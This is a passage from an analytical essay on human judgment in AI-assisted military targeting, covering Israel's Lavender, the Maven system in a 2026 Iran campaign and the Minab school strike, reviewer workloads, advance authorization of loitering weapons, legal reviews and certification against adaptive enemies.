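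The Israeli military rejected much of this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom forces may attack. The military said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

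Part of the military's reply is compatible with the officers' accounts, because an army can require independent checks and then put its staff under so much pressure that they skip them. But a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction, whatever the military calls the database, so one side must be wrong on that point. Six anonymous officers agree on specific figures, which is fairly strong evidence, though outsiders cannot check it. An expert who spoke to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, suggested that policymakers press Israel on how its human review process actually works. Logs of those reviews would help resolve the disagreement more than another general denial would.

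### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says the first day's total was ten times what the US military could process before it had Maven.

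Besides Claude, xAI's Grok also contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration the Pentagon's AI chief made in June. He made it in a lawsuit against xAI, presumably to stress how much the military needed Grok.

Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". He doesn't define in his statement when either period starts or ends. Software might match a detection to a file in seconds, but that time can hardly include a commander weighing civilian harm, and if it did, his claim would support the critics.

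Officials were much clearer that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI helped his staff sift through data in seconds. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he said in a video statement carried by Newswav, a Malaysian news app. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that even the leaders of the House committee that oversees the military did not clearly understand what the software was doing in Iran.

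Cooper's promise is probably true, but it would be true whether an officer studied each target for an hour or approved a page of them in a morning.

### Seconds per target

How long a reviewer has can be estimated with one formula:

seconds per target = reviewers × hours × 3,600 × share of time spent reviewing ÷ targets

Suppose five reviewers each work a 12-hour shift and spend half of it reviewing targets. Together they have 5 × 12 × 3,600 × 0.5 = 108,000 seconds, or 108 seconds per target if they have to clear 1,000. The staffing is hypothetical, because the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets for the Iran campaign, and different assumptions would change the result a lot.

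| Hypothetical reviewers, 12-hour shifts, half their time on review | Targets per day | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 108 seconds |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| 50 | 1,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 433 (the average if 13,000 targets spread evenly over 30 days) | About 4 minutes |

Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in a 2024 study that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. With Maven, its targeting cell of about 20 people had roughly matched a cell of 2,000 in the Iraq war. If those 20 people divided the decisions evenly and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

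Such figures can help test a claim of careful review. Five reviewers cannot look closely at a thousand new targets a day, whatever their armed force's directives require. But the figures do not show how much scrutiny any particular target received. Planners had probably studied many of the first day's targets in Iran for months or years before the war, so the last review added to earlier work. Several people may also examine one target in turn.

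An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. With 30 hours to review 1,000 targets, a team could spend 30 seconds on each of 900 easy ones and 13.5 minutes on each of the 100 hard ones. This is sensible if reviewers can tell which targets are hard, but a site listed for years as a military compound looks easy even if the listing is out of date.

### The school in Minab

Before midday on 28 February, an airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

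A week later, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the school stood on the interior border of a Revolutionary Guard site and called for a war-crimes investigation. Neither the United States nor Israel had claimed responsibility by then. US officials have since confirmed to several news organisations that American forces were involved, and the UN mission found that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles.

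EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes the fullest account of how the school became a target, which Bloomberg based on sources who took part in the Pentagon's internal review. US military records still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. The sources thought some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and changes to their team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

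AI probably played a part in the strike, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this, and the evidence comes from anonymous sources. In July, Just Security noted that nobody had yet publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. The most recent reporting then was that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. That fits well with Bloomberg's later account. The file was wrong, the software passed the mistake on, and people who might have stopped it either trusted the list or ignored the warnings.

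It is harder to tell whether the school would have survived without Maven. Outdated files have misled planners before. In May 1999, American bombers killed three people at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not have the embassy's correct location either. No AI was involved in that strike, and a planner with the same outdated file on Minab could have made the same mistake in 2026 without Maven.

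Maven may have mattered mainly because of its speed. Bloomberg's sources said that work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. An analyst with doubts about a site might have used those hours to mention them to someone. The sources' complaint about overconfidence also suggests that an entry from an old database looked more reliable once it appeared as a recommendation, although nobody had checked it again.

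Official inquiries have made little information public. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

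The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Amnesty International concluded from its own research that the US authorities "could, and should, have known it was a school building". It wanted investigators to examine how the military may have used AI at each step, from gathering intelligence to choosing precautions.

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but hardly anyone had argued that Maven launched the missiles. It is still unclear what the person who approved the target knew about it, and a published investigation could answer that.

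### The September hearing in Congress

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions. They worried about autonomous weapons, but also about software that identifies and recommends targets, because such software shortens the time a person has to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

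The hearing appears to be the one described on the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* page. The commission, a bipartisan body in the House, heard from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, a Ukrainian governance institute, an ethicist, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment. It also entered Abraham's article on Lavender into the record.

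Feldstein made a similar case to O'Connor in November. He said operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence, so there will be mistakes. He also worried that one flaw in the software's design can cause outsized problems, because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. A bad rule for matching pictures to files can affect every target on the list, so it can cause more errors than a tired analyst who misreads one picture.

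The commission listed nobody from the Pentagon as a witness. The department generally answers this criticism as Cooper did in March, by saying that people always make the final decision. Stanley adds that the tools are there to "amplify human judgment". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, made the same distinction in Task & Purpose, a military news site, between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them.

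None of this really answers the witnesses, who accept that a person approves the target but doubt that the approval changes much. A useful answer would include how many targets reviewers reject and why.

Several bills in Congress would do more than restate that a human must decide. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require a commander or operator to verify each target with a secondary source. The requirement would last five years. The secondary source could not be AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

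Requiring officers to check a recommendation against a non-AI source is a good idea, but Minab shows how it could fail. The old military record of the school was a non-AI source. An officer who checked Maven's recommendation against it would have found that they agreed, and might well have complied with the rule. To catch the mistake, he would have needed something that the software had not already relied on, such as a recent photograph.

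A Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for extra review. That would help with a blurry image of a truck, but probably not with a wrong entry that the system doesn't flag as uncertain. In June, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported on a House proposal to extend Directive 3000.09 to software that helps select targets and plan missions. The directive is the Pentagon's main policy on human judgment, but it currently deals with weapons, so a list of a thousand recommended targets can fall outside it.

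### Could the same software protect civilians?

People chose targets badly long before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, overwhelmed and within range of enemy aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Staff could use software, which doesn't get tired, to challenge many of those assumptions.

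Every night, software could compare each site on a target list with the latest satellite picture and flag any that had changed. If it found a new wall through a compound, a separate gate or painted lines in a yard, it would send the file back to an analyst. People could never do this for 13,000 targets. The software would not need to be very accurate, because checking a false alarm takes an analyst ten minutes, while a strike on a school it missed may kill a hundred people. It could also search public maps and school websites, or estimate how many people are in a building at a given hour.

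Summers doubts that Western armies can keep their present form of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed, and wants them to use the same technology to redesign that oversight. He thinks allied governments should agree on which judgments remain human before they fully integrate these systems. Joseph Votel, a retired general, favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

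Minab is not a good reason to dismiss this, since the military emphasized tools other than the ones that might have caught the mistake. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". He also thought that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Without those checks, an armed force can't tell whether its software is making things better or worse.

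Armies may not use the software this way, however. Someone has to act on the flags, and the Pentagon has been losing the people who would. The Trump administration has sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains the military to reduce civilian harm, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. More warnings might not have helped at Minab if commanders bypassed the ones they had about outdated intelligence.

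An army can also use the time it saves to review more targets. If software halves the work of reviewing a target and the commander then asks for twice as many, each reviewer is as busy as before. Feldstein said that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, though the war had not produced the victory that had seemed likely from the pace of strikes. With few targets left, reviewers should have had time to check them.

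### How much judgment a reviewer has

Reviewers are in principle well placed to exercise judgment, because they work far from the shooting and the software cannot fire without someone's approval. How much judgment they exercise in practice depends on working conditions that armed forces seldom disclose.

Independent information is usually the weakest of the five conditions. Nearly everything the reviewer knows about the warehouse reaches him through the system whose proposal he is checking. He may have dozens of sources on his screen but only one that bears on whether the warehouse is a depot. A fresh picture or a call to someone who knows the town could improve his judgment more than another data feed.

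Staff who approve machine-generated targets in principle have more time than a missile-defence crew, because a target such as a warehouse will usually still be there tomorrow. For fixed targets, the time pressure comes mostly from the attack plan. A commander who wants a thousand strikes on the first day to achieve surprise has a real military reason to hurry, but could also hire more reviewers or leave the doubtful sites for later.

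Competent reviewers know when the software tends to fail. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate was only 30 percent. The current version is surely much better, but reviewers need figures like these for the version they use and the kind of target they are reviewing. They also have to keep up their own skill at reading images, which may fade if they only confirm what the software has found. Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how often people in their position notice errors.

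A reviewer's freedom to reject a target depends largely on his superiors. Nobody threatens him as Russian officers threaten the soldiers they send forward, but he may have a quota, formal or informal. Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham described constant pressure to produce more targets. Under that pressure, a reviewer will have to justify rejecting a fifth of the list, but not approving all of it.

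Staff at this stage can prevent an attack by refusing to approve the target. But those who doubt a target can often only warn, and at Minab the people with authority reportedly went ahead despite warnings. Even a veto may not last. If a reviewer rejects the warehouse on Monday because he sees children in the yard, and nobody corrects the file, the software may propose it again on Tuesday to a colleague who notices only the trucks.

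## Commanders and lawyers who authorize force in advance

A commander who authorizes force in advance approves only a class of targets, an area and a time window, and learns afterwards, if at all, which truck or radar the weapon hit. Officers who approve machine-generated targets at least see the particular warehouse or name they are approving.

In the 1980s, the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that flew to the area an enemy ship might have reached by then, searched with radar, and attacked what it found. The Navy never fired it at an enemy. Deveraux (2026) explains in *A Human-Centric Framework* that such weapons did not spread partly because they cost too much to fire without knowing a target was there. Cheap drones weaken that objection, so authorizing attacks before a target is found could become routine.

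### A loitering weapon and a box on the map

Suppose two truck-mounted rocket launchers are firing at a brigade from farmland 30 kilometres behind the enemy's front. They move after every salvo, so their coordinates soon go out of date, and jamming would probably cut the link to any drone sent to find them. The brigade's staff decides to use a loitering weapon, which can circle over an area for hours and dive into a target when it finds one.

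An intelligence officer draws a ten-by-five-kilometre box around the sites the launchers have fired from, and excludes a village and a 500-metre margin around it. The staff chooses a target class that the weapon's software can recognize, sets the hours when the weapon may attack, and decides how much civilian harm to accept. Rules of engagement, the orders that specify who may use force against what, determine whether the brigade commander may approve the launch or must ask a higher headquarters.

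American staffs also estimate how many civilians an attack would probably harm, based on factors such as the weapon's blast and the buildings near the target. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) explains that a higher estimate sends the decision to a higher-ranking commander but does not settle whether the attack is lawful. Someone still has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

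After the commander approves, an operator enters the limits and launches. The weapon flies to the box, compares what its sensors detect with the shape and heat of a launcher, and attacks if the match is close enough. If it finds nothing by the end of the window, it flies back or destroys itself. The brigade may not know for hours which of these happened. Deveraux, who supports such missions, concedes that many strikes would go unobserved.

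| Limit | What the commander approves | What could change after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Truck-mounted rocket launchers | A launcher's crew climbs down and surrenders |
| Area | 50 square kilometres of farmland, without the village | Villagers leave home and sleep in the fields |
| Time window | 02:00 to 06:00 | A bus of evacuees takes the farm road at 03:00 |
| Expected civilian harm | At most one civilian for each launcher | The bus stops beside a launcher, and the sensors cannot count the passengers |
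| Rules of engagement | Attacks on launchers, on the brigade commander's authority | A ceasefire begins at 04:00 |

### What the commander and the lawyer can know before launch

The commander can find out in advance whether anyone farms at night, where the road leads, and how the weapon performed in tests. He can also estimate how often things will go wrong, though he cannot know when or where.

The time window has a large effect on that estimate. If buses of evacuees enter the box at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives during the mission is 1 − e^(−t/10), where t is the window in hours. That is about 5 percent for half an hour and 33 percent for four hours. A commander who thinks of buses as rare might not expect one to arrive during a third of his four-hour missions, though most of these buses would never pass near a launcher.

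A large box similarly raises the risk of misidentification, because the weapon may examine more vehicles. If software mistakes one farm truck in 200 for a rocket launcher and the weapon examines 100 farm trucks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent, assuming the mistakes are independent. A pilot who has already picked out a single vehicle runs the 0.5 percent risk only once.

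Rocket launchers are military objects, so the target class is easy to justify legally. Before launch, a legal adviser can also ask how recent the information about the village is and whether the weapon's approval allows its use near civilians. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the law would also require the brigade to send a reconnaissance drone first if that was feasible and would make identification noticeably more reliable. The brigade would also have to use a weapon under human control instead if it could do the job with less civilian harm and no serious extra risk or loss of effectiveness.

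The adviser cannot assess the scene around the launcher at the moment of attack, so he can only judge whether the limits allow enough margin for unexpected events.

### The reviews a weapon must pass

Before the brigade receives the weapon, other people have decided that it is fit to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has reviewed weapons for compliance with the law of war since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton 2026, *Winning by the Rules*).

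A launcher-hunting drone would probably pass review, because users can direct it at military targets. The reviewers might add a condition, such as a ban on use in towns. They can't assess the area where the brigade will use the drone, because nobody has defined it yet.

For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review, once before development and again before fielding. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment and stays within limits of time and area. The 2023 version exempts four kinds of weapon:

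- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects
- supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military needs, though not the legal review. The exemptions cover most of the defensive guns that navies and armies have used for decades, but not the brigade's loitering weapon. They give developers a reason to add an operator who selects each target, since even a two-second tap might exempt the weapon from the senior review.

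Outsiders can hardly tell how strict that review is. The Pentagon refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any particular weapon had gone through it.

Testing is meant to show how a weapon behaves in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which is harder when the weapon's software learns from data. Wood and Hamilton explain that armies have good reason to retrain such software on recent data from the war, but that even small changes to the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Armies may also need longer to test one version than to build the next.

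### Proposals to speed up the reviews

In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also worried that adversaries would manipulate poorly tested weapons to cause incidents, so that allies would withdraw American access to bases and airspace. He asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on these weapons, had its own staff to analyse civilian harm during development.

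Wood and Hamilton propose a different way to save time. Armed forces would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, which could choose to consult them during development. A lawyer who saw a problem in an early design could save the firm from rebuilding every later version, and reviewers would have better evidence at the end.

That seems sensible as a supplement to review, but it would be a weak substitute because the firm decides whether to take the advice, and an adviser who has spent two years improving a drone may struggle to find fault with it. Faster reviews also do little to help the commander with the box unless someone tells him what changed in the latest version.

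### Lawyers advise and commanders decide

Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. In the US military, most of these advisers are judge advocates, uniformed lawyers who swear the same oath to the Constitution as other officers, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America’s Military Lawyers* (2026).

The brigade's judge advocate may tell the commander that four hours is too long, suggest one hour, ask for a reconnaissance flight, and take a serious disagreement to a more senior lawyer. He has no authority to forbid the launch. His agreement also does not make an unlawful attack lawful, since the commander remains responsible for the decision.

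The commander's decision does not excuse the others involved in an attack, who, Schmitt and Thurnher note, must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. But an order to search farmland for rocket launchers for four hours, when one hour would have been wiser, is not manifestly unlawful. In such cases the lawyer's influence depends on whether the commander listens and whether the lawyer feels safe enough to object.

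### Changes to the US military's legal staff since 2025

The lawyers' standing has probably fallen. In February 2025, Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports that the Navy's top lawyer had retired shortly before, but Defense One (2026) says all three were fired and quotes Hegseth calling them "roadblocks" to a president's orders. In March 2025, Hegseth made his own lawyer an officer in the Navy's legal corps.

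In March 2026 the Office of the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to divide legal work between uniformed judge advocates, who would concentrate on warfighting, and civilian general counsels, who would concentrate on non-operational work. The services had 45 days to assess the split and six months to carry it out. Hegseth said that legal offices had grown "bloated" and kept judge advocates from advising commanders "in the fight", as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

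Taken at face value, this could help the brigade, which needs a lawyer who knows its weapons and is available in the middle of the night. An insider quoted by Defense One (2026) had heard from some officials who saw a chance to untangle overlapping duties, but the insider suspected that the aim was to reduce accountability. In May, Hegseth set up a panel to examine the military legal system more thoroughly. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and judge advocate, objected that Hegseth had "offered no evidence" that lawyers were slowing battlefield decisions, according to Deseret News.

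It is less clear whether the legal corps has shrunk much. Federal News Network (2026) reported that the administration had moved dozens of military lawyers to other duties in the previous year. An expert told the outlet that the services could use the review to get rid of half their positions, but he was describing a possibility.

The evidence of cuts is stronger for the staff who study civilian harm. A 2022 Pentagon plan placed teams at the combatant commands to assess civilian harm and analyse the civilian environment, and created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Just Security. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the plan, possibly in violation of federal law (Stars and Stripes, 2026). ProPublica reports that the department's leaders denied the inspector general access to tools that track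 the plan's progress.

In an April letter, senators wrote that Hegseth had reportedly cut the civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands "by more than 90 percent" (Office of Senator Luján, 2026). A letter from Crow and Warren gives a similar figure, which also comes from press reports, not from the inspector general. In July, The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reported, based on an unreleased Pentagon document, that the Center of Excellence had lost most of its employees and given up a database of records. The center was also building an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

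These cuts may matter more for advance authorization than for ordinary strikes. A pilot watching a target can sometimes see a bus himself, but the commander of the loitering weapon needs someone to tell him beforehand that evacuees have been using the farm road. The civilian-harm teams were supposed to find out that kind of thing.

### The case for judging in advance

Several writers hold that a person who sets the conditions for an attack can exercise enough judgment without seeing the target. Put together, their argument has five premises:

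1. People control an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it.
2. The law requires people to make judgments about an attack, but lets them make those judgments before launch.
3. People often judge better while planning than in the last seconds before a strike.
4. Testing and training let a commander predict what the weapon will do.
5. Limits on targets, area and time confine the weapon to situations that its users have considered.

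Deveraux concludes that when a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack, the planning supplies the judgment needed to launch. He wants the Pentagon to write this into policy under four headings. Certification would cover operators and planners. Authority to launch would depend on the weapon, ranging from a joint task force for weapons that fly deep into enemy territory to perhaps a battalion for less controversial ones. Restrictions would come mainly from a checklist covering flight paths, target types, areas, and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. For accountability, he wants investigations and a database of mishaps like the one for aviation.

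Deveraux is right that people design and launch autonomous weapons, but this proves very little. People also designed and buried the landmines that have killed farmers years after a war. If those people were "always in control", as Deveraux says of people who use autonomous weapons, then someone can be in control while knowing nothing about the victim. His checklist is a better argument, because a commander can fill it in well or badly.

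Deveraux's precedents are also often much narrower than the missions he proposes. In 2003 the US Army fired artillery shells in Iraq that released small munitions to look for vehicles below, destroying nearly 50. Each munition scanned a circle about 150 metres across as it fell, and the brigade's box covers almost 3,000 times that area. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested an air-launched weapon that could loiter and search, but never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, said Pentagon leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or duration grew.

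### Proportionality when the facts change

The legal part of the argument comes from Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College. They accept that machines cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage the way the law requires. In their view, a person does the weighing beforehand and sets a numerical limit on expected civilian losses. A commander might decide that destroying a tank in an intense war justifies an expected loss of one civilian. The weapon then calls off any attack that would exceed the limit. If no civilian loss would be acceptable at that stage of the war, and the limit cannot be changed, the commander does not launch the weapon.

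The usual objection to authorizing force in advance is that proportionality depends on circumstances at the time of the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher note that a tank is a more valuable target when it is firing at friendly troops than when it is far from the front, and that a command post matters more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A launcher could be a serious threat at 02:00 but not a lawful reason to kill anyone after a ceasefire begins at 04:00.

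They reply that planners can choose very cautious limits, or adjustable ones that an operator changes before launch or by radio. The law also judges a commander by what he could reasonably expect, so he has not broken the rule on proportionality if he had good reason to expect no buses and one came anyway.

This reply protects the commander better than the passengers. A limit of one civilian per launcher works only if the weapon can distinguish an empty bus from a full one. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, but after launch there may be nobody who could notice.

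Whether the commander has judged an attack in advance depends on what counts as the attack. If it is the whole four-hour mission, he judged it before launch and the weapon carried it out. If each dive at a vehicle is a separate attack, he has approved attacks without knowing how many there will be or what will be near each target. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, which is to compare a particular harm with a particular advantage. But it is hard to apply strictly even to older weapons, since an artillery commander doesn't assess each shell.

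Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the longer a weapon operates after its last human programming, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. They also warn that planners may rely on an outdated study of how civilians move around an area. Their defence of advance judgment is therefore much stronger for a half-hour window than for a four-hour one.

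### Certification against an enemy who adapts

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who used to fly Navy fighters, argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people should demand "meaningful human certification" instead of "meaningful human control". She described two layers, in which senior people certify a target as legitimate under specific conditions and engineers must prove that the weapon can identify such a target better than a human would.

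Her case against last-second control is persuasive. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had a close view of their targets and full control of their missiles, but they mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. One controller had allowed the helicopters in, but another on the same radar plane, who was talking to the pilots, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

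Planning can fail too, as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows. Even so, Cummings thinks final approval on the ground is the most meaningful point of control for fixed, well-mapped targets. But she wrote that autonomous weapons were not ready for moving targets that appear unexpectedly, like the launchers in the box, and that nobody had solved the problem of certifying these weapons.

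Computer vision has improved greatly since 2019, but better software does not by itself solve her problem. A test measures performance against the tricks the testers thought of. Suppose the weapon recognizes launchers by their tubes and passes its test. The enemy learns this, covers the tubes with hay, and mounts drainpipes on old farm trucks so that the brigade wastes weapons on them. An adversary who wants an incident, as Gallego fears, could park a fake launcher beside a clinic. The assumption that mistakes are independent also fails, because one trick can fool the software every time.

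The brigade can retrain the software on pictures of hay-covered launchers, but then it is no longer using the version that passed the test. If it keeps the tested version, the test result becomes a less reliable guide each week to how the software will perform. A supporter of certification could reply that people also fall for decoys, and that the fair comparison is with a tired pilot at night, which is the standard Cummings sets. That standard is good, but the developer has to keep meeting it as the enemy adapts, so a certificate should probably expire after weeks rather than years.

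### Approving cases nobody thought of

Limits are supposed to keep the weapon to cases that the planners considered, but one of Deveraux's scenarios shows how they might fail. He imagines an "aerial minefield" of loitering weapons along a road that the enemy must use to move ammunition and fuel. The weapons could attack whenever they found three or more vehicles together, or a bulk fuel truck. A supply convoy would fit those criteria, but so would three ambulances, an aid convoy, or a tanker bringing diesel to a hospital's generator.

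When a commander approves attacks on a class of targets, the approval can cover attacks that no planner would approve individually. For example, approval to attack convoys could cover three ambulances traveling together. A commander who picks out one convoy and is wrong about it has at least misjudged it himself, but one who approved the class may have made no judgment about the ambulances.

Deveraux would answer that planners can choose narrower classes. For another mission, he suggests limiting targets to armoured or tracked vehicles, and he accepts that policy could bar attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that look civilian. He resists making such limits universal because the weapons would be less useful. He describes the trade-off fairly. Approving a whole class of targets is easy for radars that emit a distinctive military signal but not for trucks.

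A broader reply is that armies have always worked with general orders. A lieutenant ordered to stop all traffic on a road also acts on a class approval from superiors who have not imagined every vehicle. But the lieutenant can notice that a truck has a red cross and hold his fire, or call to ask. A weapon can do the same only if its designers thought of red crosses or its software can recognize an unusual case by itself. Future software may well recognize such cases better than some lieutenants, but until tests show that it does, a class approval needs to be narrower for a weapon than for a person.

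### The commander and his lawyer under the five conditions

The commander who approves the box the weapon will search has more time than almost anyone else who decides about force, and can take an afternoon over it. He may also have good independent information, such as reconnaissance photographs, intercepted messages and reports from people who know the valley. But this information is all about the box, and when he decides he has none about the launcher that the weapon eventually finds.

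Competence depends on training that barely exists yet. Deveraux wants the Army to create a formal qualification for operators of autonomous weapons, with classes and simulated missions, and to put one organization in charge of doctrine. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command might take on some of this work. The memo that Vincent obtained set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields. Formal qualifications and career fields will not help much, though, if commanders cannot find out how often the current version of the software makes errors such as mistaking a hay wagon for a launcher.

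Commanders can usually refuse to launch a weapon, at least when no superior has promised results. Military lawyers can object, but those in the United States saw the defense secretary fire the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025. Lawyers are also the most likely to ask that the weapon be confined to a smaller area.

A commander can prevent an attack before launch by refusing to authorize it. After launch, he can stop it only if he still has a link to the weapon and a way to abort. Suppose a four-hour mission starts at 02:00 and a drone pilot reports a bus in the area at 03:10. If the link is down, the commander can reassess the attack but cannot stop it. Planning four one-hour missions instead would have let him decide again at 03:00, 04:00 and 05:00.

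## Operators of last resort

An operator of last resort may have to stop a machine that is about to hit the wrong target, as a drone pilot does when he steers away from an ambulance. He may also have to do the machine's work himself, as an infantryman does when fog grounds the drones and Russians walk up to his dugout. Stopping a machine takes a few seconds and a working link, while replacing it takes people, weapons and skills that an army has to maintain even when the machine is doing the work.

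### Why software took over the last stretch

A pilot who flies an FPV drone by hand can in principle call off the attack until the moment of impact, but he often loses the drone before then. Watling and Reynolds' February 2025 report for RUSI estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs missed their targets. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that during his six months on a Ukrainian drone team, 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target. Including missions the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming lowered the rate to between 20 and 30 percent, which is close to RUSI's estimate.

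Russian jamming caused 31 percent of the sorties to fail, which was more than half of all failures. Even without jamming, the drones tended to lose contact near the ground, because hills and buildings blocked the signal from a pilot up to 10 kilometres away. Pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there. So even before software took over the last stretch of the flight, hand-flown drones often covered it with nobody in control.

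A terminal-guidance module is a small computer with a camera that sits beside the drone's ordinary electronics. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) compares it to an autopilot that takes over from the pilot for the last few hundred metres. Basic versions follow a patch of contrast in the picture. More advanced ones recognise types of object, which helps them keep tracking a vehicle in cluttered surroundings.

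The TFL-1, a Ukrainian module, steers a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres to its target even if the link to the operator fails, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. It costs less than $100. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that drones with the module hit the target in all ten early trial launches, but in only about half of one brigade's first 20 combat uses. With so few combat uses, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent.

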